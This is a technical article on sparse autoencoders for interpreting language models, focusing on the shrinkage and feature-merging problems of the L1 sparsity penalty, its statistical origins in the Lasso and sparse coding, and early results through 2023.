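# Sparse autoencoders for interpretability and the problems caused by the L1 sparsity penalty

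## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its L1 penalty is for

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger network, usually a language model, to find out what those numbers represent. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by working out the algorithms inside it. The autoencoder rewrites each vector of numbers as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers hope each direction matches something a person can name, such as text in Arabic or a legal citation. To keep the number of directions in each sum small, the first widely used versions added an L1 penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the directions' coefficients.

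### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the layer's activation on that token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Pythia-70M, a small open model in which this vector has 512 entries.

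Reading such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so knowing that it is active tells you very little about the picture.

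The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in its activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of n dimensions contains at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions, but when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions look slightly present too. This interference is small if few features are active at once.

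In their smallest experiment, they trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and it kept more of them as they became sparser. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

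If large models do the same, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are more feature directions than neurons and each neuron must respond to several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, still gives this account. The toy networks prove that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in language models, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far their results generalise.

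A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, three tokens remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, two tokens remain equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The case for the method doesn't depend on the superposition hypothesis, though. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having in any case.

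### The network and its loss

An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress the input. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is usually wider than the input, and the constraint is instead on how many of its units, called latents, may be active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a whole body of text may span a vast number of concepts while any one sentence contains only a few. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors of 512 entries each. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains.

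Write x for the activation. The encoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The encoder first subtracts a learned vector, b_dec, which serves as a centre for the activations. It then multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each latent, to give each latent a score for how well the centred activation matches its row. A second learned vector, b_enc, shifts the scores up or down, so a negative entry works like a threshold. ReLU then keeps positive scores unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result, called the code, is a long list of non-negative numbers, most of which should be zero.

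The decoder turns the code back into an activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here d_i is the direction of latent i, and the dictionary is the full set of these directions. Cunningham and colleagues forced each encoder row to equal the matching decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that when several latents had similar directions, their trained encoder rows pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the latents.

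Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, weighted by the sparsity coefficient λ. The absolute-value bars change nothing here because ReLU has removed the negative values. Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable, because papers scale the squared error differently. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, multiply it by one half, so their λ must be doubled to match the formula above. Bricken and colleagues average it over the entries of the vector, so their λ must be multiplied by the number of entries.

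Halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero without switching off any latents. To prevent this, training usually holds every direction at length 1.

Finding the sparsest code for an activation is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Classical techniques approximate the code by running an optimisation for each input. The autoencoder's encoder is amortised, meaning that it estimates the code in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred this approach partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that an iterative solver would be too powerful and would recover features that the language model's own simple layers could never access.

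### Why L1 stands in for L0

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of nonzero latents, small, but plain gradient descent cannot minimize it. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to decide how to change each weight. L0 counts a latent as one whether its value is 0.7 or 0.001, so its slope is zero except where a latent is exactly zero. There the count jumps and has no derivative. Adding an L0 penalty to the loss would therefore not change how plain gradient descent updates the weights.

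Unlike L0, L1 has a slope. Lowering any active latent by 0.1 reduces the penalty by 0.1λ, whether the latent is at 5 or 0.2, so the pressure does not fade as the latent approaches zero. Once the score falls below zero, ReLU holds the latent at exactly zero. Early evidence suggested that L1 is a good enough substitute for L0 to find real structure. The interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) describes a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty that recovered the known features behind a set of artificial activations. Still, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call L1 an "imperfect approximation" of L0. L1 penalizes a latent's size as well as its presence, so the latents that remain active come out too small, an effect known as shrinkage.

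In a two-dimensional example of the substitution, the activation is (1,1), the biases are zero, and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: the horizontal (1,0), the vertical (0,1) and the diagonal (1,1)/√2. One code that reconstructs the activation exactly uses the horizontal and vertical latents, each with the value 1. Another uses only the diagonal latent, with the value √2. Any weighted average of the two codes is also exact.

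| Code for (1,1) | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-and-half blend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 1.71 |
| Diagonal alone | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so only the penalty separates the codes, and the diagonal code has the lowest penalty. L1 adds up the lengths of the steps from the origin to (1,1), and the diagonal of a right triangle is shorter than its other two sides combined. Moving from the horizontal-and-vertical code towards the diagonal one, L1 falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, so its slope shows which direction is right. L0 stays at 3 for every blend in between and drops to 1 only at the very end, so its slope is zero across the blends and can't guide the search.

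The diagonal code may not be the better description. Suppose the horizontal direction stands for "green" and the vertical one for "circle". The diagonal latent then means "green circle", and the autoencoder has merged two features that a person would keep separate. Anders, Neo and colleagues created this situation in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). Their toy network stored four features in two dimensions. The features were split into two sets of two, and every input contained one feature from each set. They trained five autoencoders on this network with an L1 penalty. All five learned mostly combinations, and only one found any of the underlying features. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs could be considered the natural units, since the features always came in pairs, so they also tried data in which 75% of inputs held a lone feature.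 More autoencoders then found the true features, but not reliably.

L1 is not the only cause of this merging. In the (1,1) example, an L0 penalty, which counts active latents exactly, would also be lower if "green" and "circle" were merged, because the diagonal uses one latent instead of two.

### What λ trades, and how researchers measure it

The coefficient λ sets how much extra reconstruction error is worth accepting to reduce the L1 norm by one unit. At λ = 0, the loss gives latents no incentive to be zero. If λ is too large, every latent is zero. For example, starting from an all-zero code for (1,1), raising the diagonal latent by a tiny amount ε reduces the squared error by about 2.83ε and adds λε to the penalty, so once λ exceeds 2.83 the code with the lowest loss has no active latents and the reconstruction is (0,0). Between these extremes, a larger λ generally gives fewer active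 latents and a worse reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that for a given training method and dictionary size there is typically no way to increase sparsity without losing fidelity. Researchers can't tell from λ alone what L0 it will produce, so they train several autoencoders at different values and count the active latents.

That count, averaged over many inputs, is the L0 they report. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing methods at L0 values from 20 to 200. Earlier work had found the most interpretable latents in that range. Even 200 is well under 1% of the latents in a dictionary of 65,000.

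For reconstruction there are two common scores. Explained variance, in the definition of *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), is the fraction of the variation in the activations that survives:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2},$$

where x̄ is the average activation. An autoencoder that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

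Loss recovered asks whether the *model* can still work with the reconstruction. Researchers run the language model up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, let the remaining layers finish, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. They compare it with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when the activation is all zeros:

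$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zeroed}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeroing the layer raises it to 11.0, and splicing in the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. The score is then 1 − 0.2/8.0, or 97.5%.

High scores like this one overstate how well the autoencoder works, because they compare it with wiping out a whole layer, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. In 2024, Gao and colleagues inserted a 16-million-latent autoencoder into OpenAI's GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

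Plotting either score against L0 for autoencoders trained at many values of λ gives a method's reconstruction-sparsity frontier, which is the best reconstruction it reaches at each L0. Most of the arguments over replacing the L1 penalty have used this plot, and a method is judged better if its curve lies above the other's. The plot can mislead, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could assign every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 while explaining nothing. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good frontier as necessary but not sufficient. *Sparse but Wrong* goes further and argues that L0 is not a free choice, because setting it too low makes the autoencoder mix correlated features.

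The last measure is the number of dead latents, which take up space in the dictionary but never activate over a long stretch of data. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or roughly 100 million in all. Dead latents rarely recover by themselves. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative scores, so a latent whose score is negative on every input receives no gradient from either term of the loss.

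## The L1 penalty before language models: exact zeros, biased values and a corner at zero

The L1 penalty came to autoencoders from statistics and signal processing, where researchers had worked out its strengths and most of its faults well before anyone applied it to a language model.

### The Lasso and sparse coding

Linear regression predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of measured predictors. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights, or coefficients, with the smallest squared error, and usually gives every predictor a nonzero weight. In the early 1990s there were two standard ways to simplify the result. Subset selection keeps only the best few predictors, but a small change in the data can change the selection. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero.

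Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a method meant to combine the advantages of both. The Lasso minimises the squared error while holding the sum of the absolute coefficients under a limit t:

$$\min_\beta \sum_n \Big(y_n - \sum_j \beta_j x_{nj}\Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j |\beta_j| \le t.$$

Limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to t has the same effect as adding λ times that sum to the loss, for some λ. The Lasso therefore minimizes the sparse autoencoder's loss for a single activation, with the predictors as a fixed dictionary and the coefficients as the code.

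Tibshirani tried the Lasso on data from men about to have prostate surgery, with eight predictors of the level of prostate-specific antigen. The Lasso and subset selection kept the same three predictors. Compared with least squares, subset selection tended to give them larger coefficients, while the Lasso gave them smaller ones.

His simulations show when this matters. In one, only three of eight predictors had an effect. The Lasso selected all three 95.5% of the time, but it nearly always included irrelevant predictors too, so its selection was exactly right only 2.5% of the time. Subset selection was exactly right 24% of the time but included all three only 53.5% of the time. Shrinkage probably explains some of the Lasso's extra predictors, because a λ large enough to remove every irrelevant predictor also greatly shrinks the coefficients of the relevant ones, so a smaller λ predicts best.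 In another simulation, one predictor had a large effect and the other seven had none. The median error was 0.64 for subset selection, 0.89 for the Lasso and 2.89 for least squares. Tibshirani concluded that subset selection does best with a few large effects, the Lasso with a small to moderate number of medium-sized ones, and ridge regression with many small ones. Sparse autoencoders rest on the hope that a few features account for each activation, which is closest to the case of a few large effects, where subset selection does better than the Lasso.

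The Lasso uses a fixed dictionary. In the same year, Olshausen and Field (1996) learned one from data in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wanted to explain why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. Their method, sparse coding, represents an image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimises the squared error plus λ times a sparseness cost. It optimises the weights separately for each image, and after every 100 images it slightly adjusts the patterns to lower the average cost. After about 400,000 presentations of 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature photographs, most of the 192 learned patterns were localised edges much like those the neurons respond to.

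This result did not depend on L1. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) as penalties on a weight a, and all three gave similar patterns. They used log(1 + a²) for the main experiment.

### Why weak values vanish and strong ones shrink

The behaviour of the L1 penalty is easiest to see with one latent f that has to match a target x. The loss is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda |f|.$$

Suppose x is positive. For positive f, the slope of the loss is −2(x − f) + λ, which equals zero at f = x − λ/2. If x is larger than λ/2, this point is positive and is the minimum. If x is smaller than λ/2, the slope is positive for every positive f and negative for every negative f, so the loss falls towards zero from both sides and the minimum is at exactly zero. Negative targets behave in the same way with the signs reversed. The full solution is

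$$f^* = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max\big(|x| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\big).$$

This rule is called soft thresholding. Bach, Jenatton and colleagues derive it in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) with a factor of one half on the squared error, so their threshold is λ instead of λ/2.

Replacing |f| with f² gives the ridge solution, x/(1 + λ). Replacing it with an L0 penalty, which charges λ for any nonzero value, gives hard thresholding. Dropping the latent then costs x² and keeping it costs λ, so the best choice is to keep the target unchanged if x² exceeds λ and otherwise output zero. With λ = 1, the three penalties give:

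| Target | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

L1 subtracts the same amount from every value it doesn't set to zero, so smaller values shrink by a larger percentage. The value shrinks by 42% when the target is 1.2 and by 17% when the target is 3. Changing λ can't separate the zeroing from the shrinkage, because λ/2 is both the threshold and the amount subtracted. In early 2024 researchers measured this shrinkage in autoencoders trained on language models.

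The one-variable solution applies to a whole code when the dictionary directions are at right angles, because the loss then splits into a separate problem for each latent. The target in each problem is the activation's component along that latent's direction. For non-negative codes, a ReLU encoder can solve this case exactly if its weight rows are the dictionary directions and every bias is −λ/2. When directions overlap, the problems are no longer separate, because each latent's target depends on how much of the activation the other latents reconstruct.

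The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because |f| has a corner at zero. At f = 0, the squared error has slope −2x, where x is the target. The penalty's slope jumps from −λ to λ there, so f stays at zero whenever 2|x| is less than λ. A smooth symmetric penalty has zero slope at f = 0, so f always moves at least slightly towards a nonzero target. Olshausen and Field's log(1 + f²) is one such penalty. With λ = 1, it gives f ≈ 0.15 for a target of 0.3 and f ≈ 2.67 for a target of 3. It shrinks large values less than L1 does, but doesn't reduce small nonzero values to exactly zero.

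Tibshirani explains the zeros with a picture of the two-coefficient case. The pairs of coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most t form a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. Pairs with equal squared error form ellipses around the least-squares solution. The Lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the diamond, which is often a corner. Ridge regression replaces the diamond with a circle, which has no corners.

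Other penalties have corners too. If the penalty is the sum of |β|^q, every q up to 1 can produce exact zeros, and smaller values of q come closer to counting the nonzero coefficients. Tibshirani points out that q = 1 is the smallest value for which the allowed region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With a convex loss and a convex penalty, every local minimum is a global one, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a poor solution. This was a strong reason to prefer L1 in regression, but it applies only when the dictionary is fixed. Bach and colleagues note that learning the dictionary and the codes together is not a convex problem under any of these penalties.

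### Gradient descent at the corner

The same corner can keep gradient descent from settling at zero. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 1, the best value of f is exactly zero. If gradient descent starts at f = 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, the slope is 2(0.05 − 0.1) + 1 = 0.9, so the first step moves f by −0.09, to −0.04. There the slope is 2(−0.04 − 0.1) − 1 = −1.28, and the next step takes f to 0.088. The two steps after that take it to −0.010 and 0.112. Near a smooth minimum, the slope shrinks toward zero, which shortens the steps. The L1 penalty's slope keeps its full size right up to zero, so f keeps overshooting.

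Subgradient descent usually shrinks the step size over time, which makes the jumps smaller. At the corner, where the derivative does not exist, it uses any slope between −λ and λ. The method converges, but the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that with an L1 penalty it "rarely produces exactly sparse iterates", meaning that the coefficients usually become very small without reaching zero.

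Proximal methods handle the error and the penalty in separate steps. They first take a gradient step on the squared error alone, then move to the point that best balances a low penalty against staying close to where that step ended. For L1, the second step is soft thresholding again, with a threshold equal to the step size times λ. In the example, the gradient step moves f from 0.05 to 0.06. This is below the threshold of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so f becomes exactly zero. It stays at zero because the next gradient step only reaches 0.02, which is also below the threshold. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes this procedure under its usual name, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, and notes that it also works with the noisy gradients of small batches.

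Proximal methods also converge faster. According to Bach and colleagues, the error after t steps falls roughly as 1/√t for subgradient descent, 1/t for the basic proximal method and 1/t² for its accelerated version. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one thousandth takes about a million steps with subgradient descent, a thousand with the basic proximal method and 32 with the accelerated version.

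A proximal step is harder to use in an autoencoder because the penalty applies to the latents, while the optimiser controls only the weights that produce them. Liu, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Linearly-Constrained Nonsmooth Optimization for Training Autoencoders*, solved this by giving every latent on every training example its own free variable. They let this variable exceed the ReLU's output and penalised the gap between the two. They proved that this relaxed problem has the same minimisers as the original under mild conditions. Their algorithm combines proximal steps with smoothing, which replaces a sharp corner with a narrow curve that has a slope everywhere. On randomly generated data and one real dataset, it reached lower training error and sparser solutions than stochastic gradient descent and its variants Adam and Adadelta.

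The extra variables would be a serious obstacle at the scale of language models. The largest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained would need about a quadrillion of them, one for each latent on each activation. A ReLU autoencoder also needs the method less, because the ReLU already produces exact zeros. For the same reason, the bouncing in the example doesn't carry over directly to ReLU autoencoders, though the corner might harm them in some other way.

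### Trading L1 for weight decay

Another approach removes the corner by changing the variables. Ziyin and Wang (2023), in *spred*, write each coefficient as a product, f = uw, and replace λ|f| with (λ/2)(u² + w²). This penalty on squared parameters is weight decay, a standard part of neural network training. For a given f, the sum u² + w² is smallest when u and w have equal size, where it equals 2|f|. The smallest possible penalty for f is therefore exactly λ|f|, but the new loss has no corner in u or w.

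Ziyin and Wang trace the idea to a 1998 suggestion by Yves Grandvalet and to later proofs for linear models and for convex losses. They extend it to any differentiable loss and show that each local minimum of the new problem corresponds to one of the original L1 problem. The change of variables may therefore lead to a bad minimum only if the L1 problem already had it.

On the one-variable example, starting with u = w = √0.05 and using the same step size, the three methods go as follows:

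| Step | Plain gradient descent | Proximal method | Product uw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 3 | −0.010 | 0 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.024 |

The product shrinks by about 15% at each step without overshooting and falls below one millionth within about 65 steps. Ziyin and Wang suggest cutting off values below about 10⁻⁶ in linear models and 10⁻³ in neural networks to save training time.

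Ziyin and Wang tested the method on a Lasso problem with a known exact solution, using the best of four learning rates for each algorithm. The product version matched the exact solution at every level of sparsity. Gradient descent applied directly to the L1 loss, which they describe as the popular way to use L1 in deep learning, never reached a sparse solution. The extra variables at most double the resources needed for training, and in an image classification network they added less than 5% to the time per step.

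The method has the same minima as L1, so it shrinks values by the same amount. A target of 3 still ends at 2.5 when λ = 1. Fixing how the optimiser handles the corner does not reduce this bias.

Products of more than two variables do change the penalty. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, explain that a product of K factors with weight decay behaves like a penalty on |f| raised to the power 2/K, which is closer to L0 once K exceeds 2. But the product also creates a flat region around zero, because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by all the others and almost disappears when every factor is small. In their example, the target is 1, K is odd and every factor starts at −1. With an ordinary small learning rate, the factors never cross zero to reach the target. They propose a separate learning rate for each coefficient that cancels most of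 this effect. In image classification networks, this gave sparser solutions than L1 without losing accuracy.

### When L1 and L0 choose different codes

Shrinkage changes the values of the latents that L1 keeps. L1 can also keep the wrong latents. Suppose activations have four entries and the dictionary contains the four coordinate axes and two further directions of length 1:

$$a = (\sqrt{0.97},\, 0.1,\, 0.1,\, 0.1), \qquad b = (-\sqrt{0.97},\, 0.1,\, 0.1,\, 0.1).$$

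The activation is (0, 1, 1, 1). Setting the latents for a and b to 5 each reconstructs it perfectly, because their large first entries cancel and their small entries add up to 1 in each of the other positions. This code has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 10. Setting the latents for the last three axes to 1 each also reconstructs it perfectly, with an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 3. An L0 penalty therefore favours the first code, while an L1 penalty strongly favours the second.

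No choice of λ fixes this. When λ is below 2, the code with the lowest L1-penalised loss uses the three axes, each with the value 1 − λ/2. When λ is 2 or more, every latent is zero, so the two-latent code never appears. *Between hard and soft thresholding*, a 2018 analysis of sparse optimisation methods, proves that this kind of failure occurs more generally. For some problems, no λ gives a solution that is both sparse and as good as the best solution with a single nonzero entry, and the same is true of other convex penalties.

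The two-latent code is the better description if features a and b, both strongly present, produced the activation, and in that case L1 gives the wrong answer. If the three axis features produced it, L1 is right and L0 is wrong.

L1 and L0 agree when the dictionary has low coherence, meaning that no two directions are close to parallel or opposite. The usual measure, μ, is the largest absolute inner product between any two directions of length 1. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that a code with k active latents is the sparsest possible, and that minimising L1 finds it, whenever

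$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In the example, a and the first axis have an inner product of 0.985, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent.

The guarantee also covers too few active directions to be useful for the dictionaries used on language models. A dictionary of 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.044, even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, and this limits k to 11. That is below the lowest L0 at which Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing autoencoders. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and L1 often finds the sparsest code at values of k well above it, but the theory that justified L1 in signal processing does not guarantee that it will do so here.

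Statisticians had several remedies for the bias. Xu and colleagues list three, the adaptive Lasso and the SCAD and MCP penalties, all of which shrink large coefficients less than L1 does. Reweighted L1 does this by solving the L1 problem repeatedly, each time lowering the penalty on coefficients that were large in the previous round. In *Iterative Log Thresholding*, Malioutov and Aravkin (2013) used the close connection between reweighted L1 and a logarithmic penalty to replace the repeated solving with a single thresholding rule. They found that this rule recovered sparse signals more accurately than either soft or hard thresholding.

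A logarithmic penalty can also correct the choice of latents. If the penalty on each latent is log(1 + |f|/0.01), the total is 12.4 for the code with two latents at 5 and 13.8 for the code with three latents at 1, so the ranking now agrees with L0. This penalty still has a corner at zero, so it still produces exact zeros. It is not convex, but an autoencoder's training problem is non-convex anyway.

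### Sparse autoencoders before 2022

Long before researchers used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, they trained them mostly to learn features for classifying images. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) say that L1 "is used in few papers involving sparse auto-encoders", although it would seem the most natural penalty because of its role in sparse coding.

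Bengio and colleagues describe several alternatives but found no clear comparison of them in the literature. Some researchers used a penalty to push down the hidden units' biases so that the units would activate less often, although the weights could grow to compensate. Others applied the log(1 + h²) penalty from sparse coding to each unit's output h. A third group controlled each unit's average output over many examples, typically pulling it towards a target such as 0.05 with a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

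Controlling each unit's average activation doesn't ensure that any particular input has a sparse code. If every unit were fully active on the same 5% of inputs and silent on the rest, each would meet a target of 0.05, but those inputs would have completely dense codes. Makhzani and Frey (2013) raised this objection to such penalties in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*.

Predictive sparse decomposition, a 2008 method that Bengio and colleagues place between sparse coding and autoencoders, minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the codes. It optimises the codes for each input, as in sparse coding, but also penalises their squared distance from the output of a fast encoder. After training, the encoder alone produces the features, without the slow optimisation for each input. The extra penalty also favours codes that a simple encoder can predict. Fully optimised sparse codes can change abruptly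 when the input changes slightly, which makes them hard to predict and awkward to use inside a larger network.

The other parts of the later design were developed separately. In *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, Johnson and Corcoran (2013) studied autoencoders with ReLU hidden units and related them to sparse coding. In 2021, Liu and colleagues described ReLU autoencoders with weight decay and an L1 term on the hidden units as widely used.

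Makhzani and Frey used no penalty. Their k-sparse autoencoder computes a score for every hidden unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It reconstructs the input from the units it kept and updates only the weights attached to them. This fixes the number of active units in advance, leaves no λ to tune and avoids shrinking the values that are kept. On images of handwritten digits, k = 100 produced small local strokes, k = 40 produced longer ones, and k = 10 produced patterns that were too global. The features led to better classification than those from several other methods, including denoising autoencoders. Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to language models in 2024, under the name TopK.

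Makhzani and Frey also asked when a single pass through an encoder can pick out the right units. Suppose an input is an exact sum of k dictionary directions, with strengths running from z₁ for the strongest to z_k for the weakest. If the encoder scores each direction by its inner product with the input, the k highest scores belong to the true directions whenever

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}.$$

Interference from the other active directions changes any score by at most kμz₁, and the condition keeps this too small for an absent direction to score higher than a present one. At a coherence of 0.044, the result covers 11 directions of equal strength, but only two if the strongest is four times as strong as the weakest. As with the bound for L1, an encoder may do better on typical inputs. The condition still shows that a fast encoder has the most trouble when weak features occur alongside strong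 ones.

When k was small, such as 15, the k-sparse autoencoder selected a few units early in training, and those units became stronger each time they were selected. The others never received a gradient, and Makhzani and Frey called them "dead" hidden units. They solved this by starting with k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance to learn, and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training. The same problem later returned at a much larger scale.

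## How sparse autoencoders became a standard tool, 2022 to 2024

The superposition hypothesis gave sparse coding a new use. If a language model represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, researchers need a way to recover the feature directions without knowing beforehand what they represent. A sparse autoencoder can learn directions from unlabeled activations. In 2022 it was unclear whether these would be the directions the model uses or just a convenient set for reconstructing activations.

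### Toy data with known answers

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, built artificial activations from known features so that they could check whether a sparse autoencoder recovered them. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions and made each activation a sum of a few of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true direction, they found the closest direction in the learned dictionary and measured the cosine of the angle between the two. They then averaged these cosines to get a score, where 1 means perfect recovery.

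With a suitable λ, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions, as it did when λ was too low. Suitable values of λ spanned almost a factor of ten. Dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features still worked, so nobody had to know that number in advance.

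Larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger λ, partly because Sharkey and colleagues had divided the L1 term by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the effective penalty.

The true features in real activations are unknown, so learned features can't be checked against them. In the toy data, the right settings could be recognized even without knowing the true features. For example, dictionaries of different sizes learned the same directions, and the reconstruction error barely changed over a range of λ. When Sharkey and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from a small six-layer language model, these signs were faint or missing, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different directions. Sharkey later suspected that they had not trained the autoencoders for long enough.

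The toy result was easy to check. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023) replicated it and came with public code, which the original lacked. It mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had already replicated the result.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, investigated whether real activations are sparse sums of directions, as the toy activations were by construction. They fitted sparse codes with an L1 penalty, using an iterative solver instead of an autoencoder, and divided the final loss by the penalty weight λ times the average size of the largest coefficient. This ratio equals the number of active features if the reconstruction is perfect and all active features are equally strong. On synthetic data, it closely tracked the true number up to about 20 active features.

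The ratio was much lower for the token embeddings of several small language models than for random Gaussian vectors, and every layer of four BERT models also appeared sparse. These results support the assumption behind the method, though they don't show that the directions mean anything. Counting nonzero coefficients worked less well because, on synthetic data, the count exceeded the true number of features. The Lasso had similarly kept irrelevant predictors in Tibshirani's simulations.

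### Pythia-70M: readable latents and a damaged model

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, in a project that Sharkey supervised, reported the first convincing results on a real language model. The later conference version lists Robert Huben first, so some work cites it as Huben and colleagues. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output. For the main interpretability test on Pythia-70M, they used dictionaries of 1,024 latents, twice the width of the stream. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single GPU.

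Reading thousands of latents by hand would have taken too long, so they used an automated test that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons:

1. Find the text fragments on which a latent is most active, and show five of them to GPT-4 with the latent's value on each token.
2. Ask GPT-4 for a short explanation of when the latent activates.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the latent's values on ten new fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random.
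4. Score the latent by the correlation between the predicted and true values.

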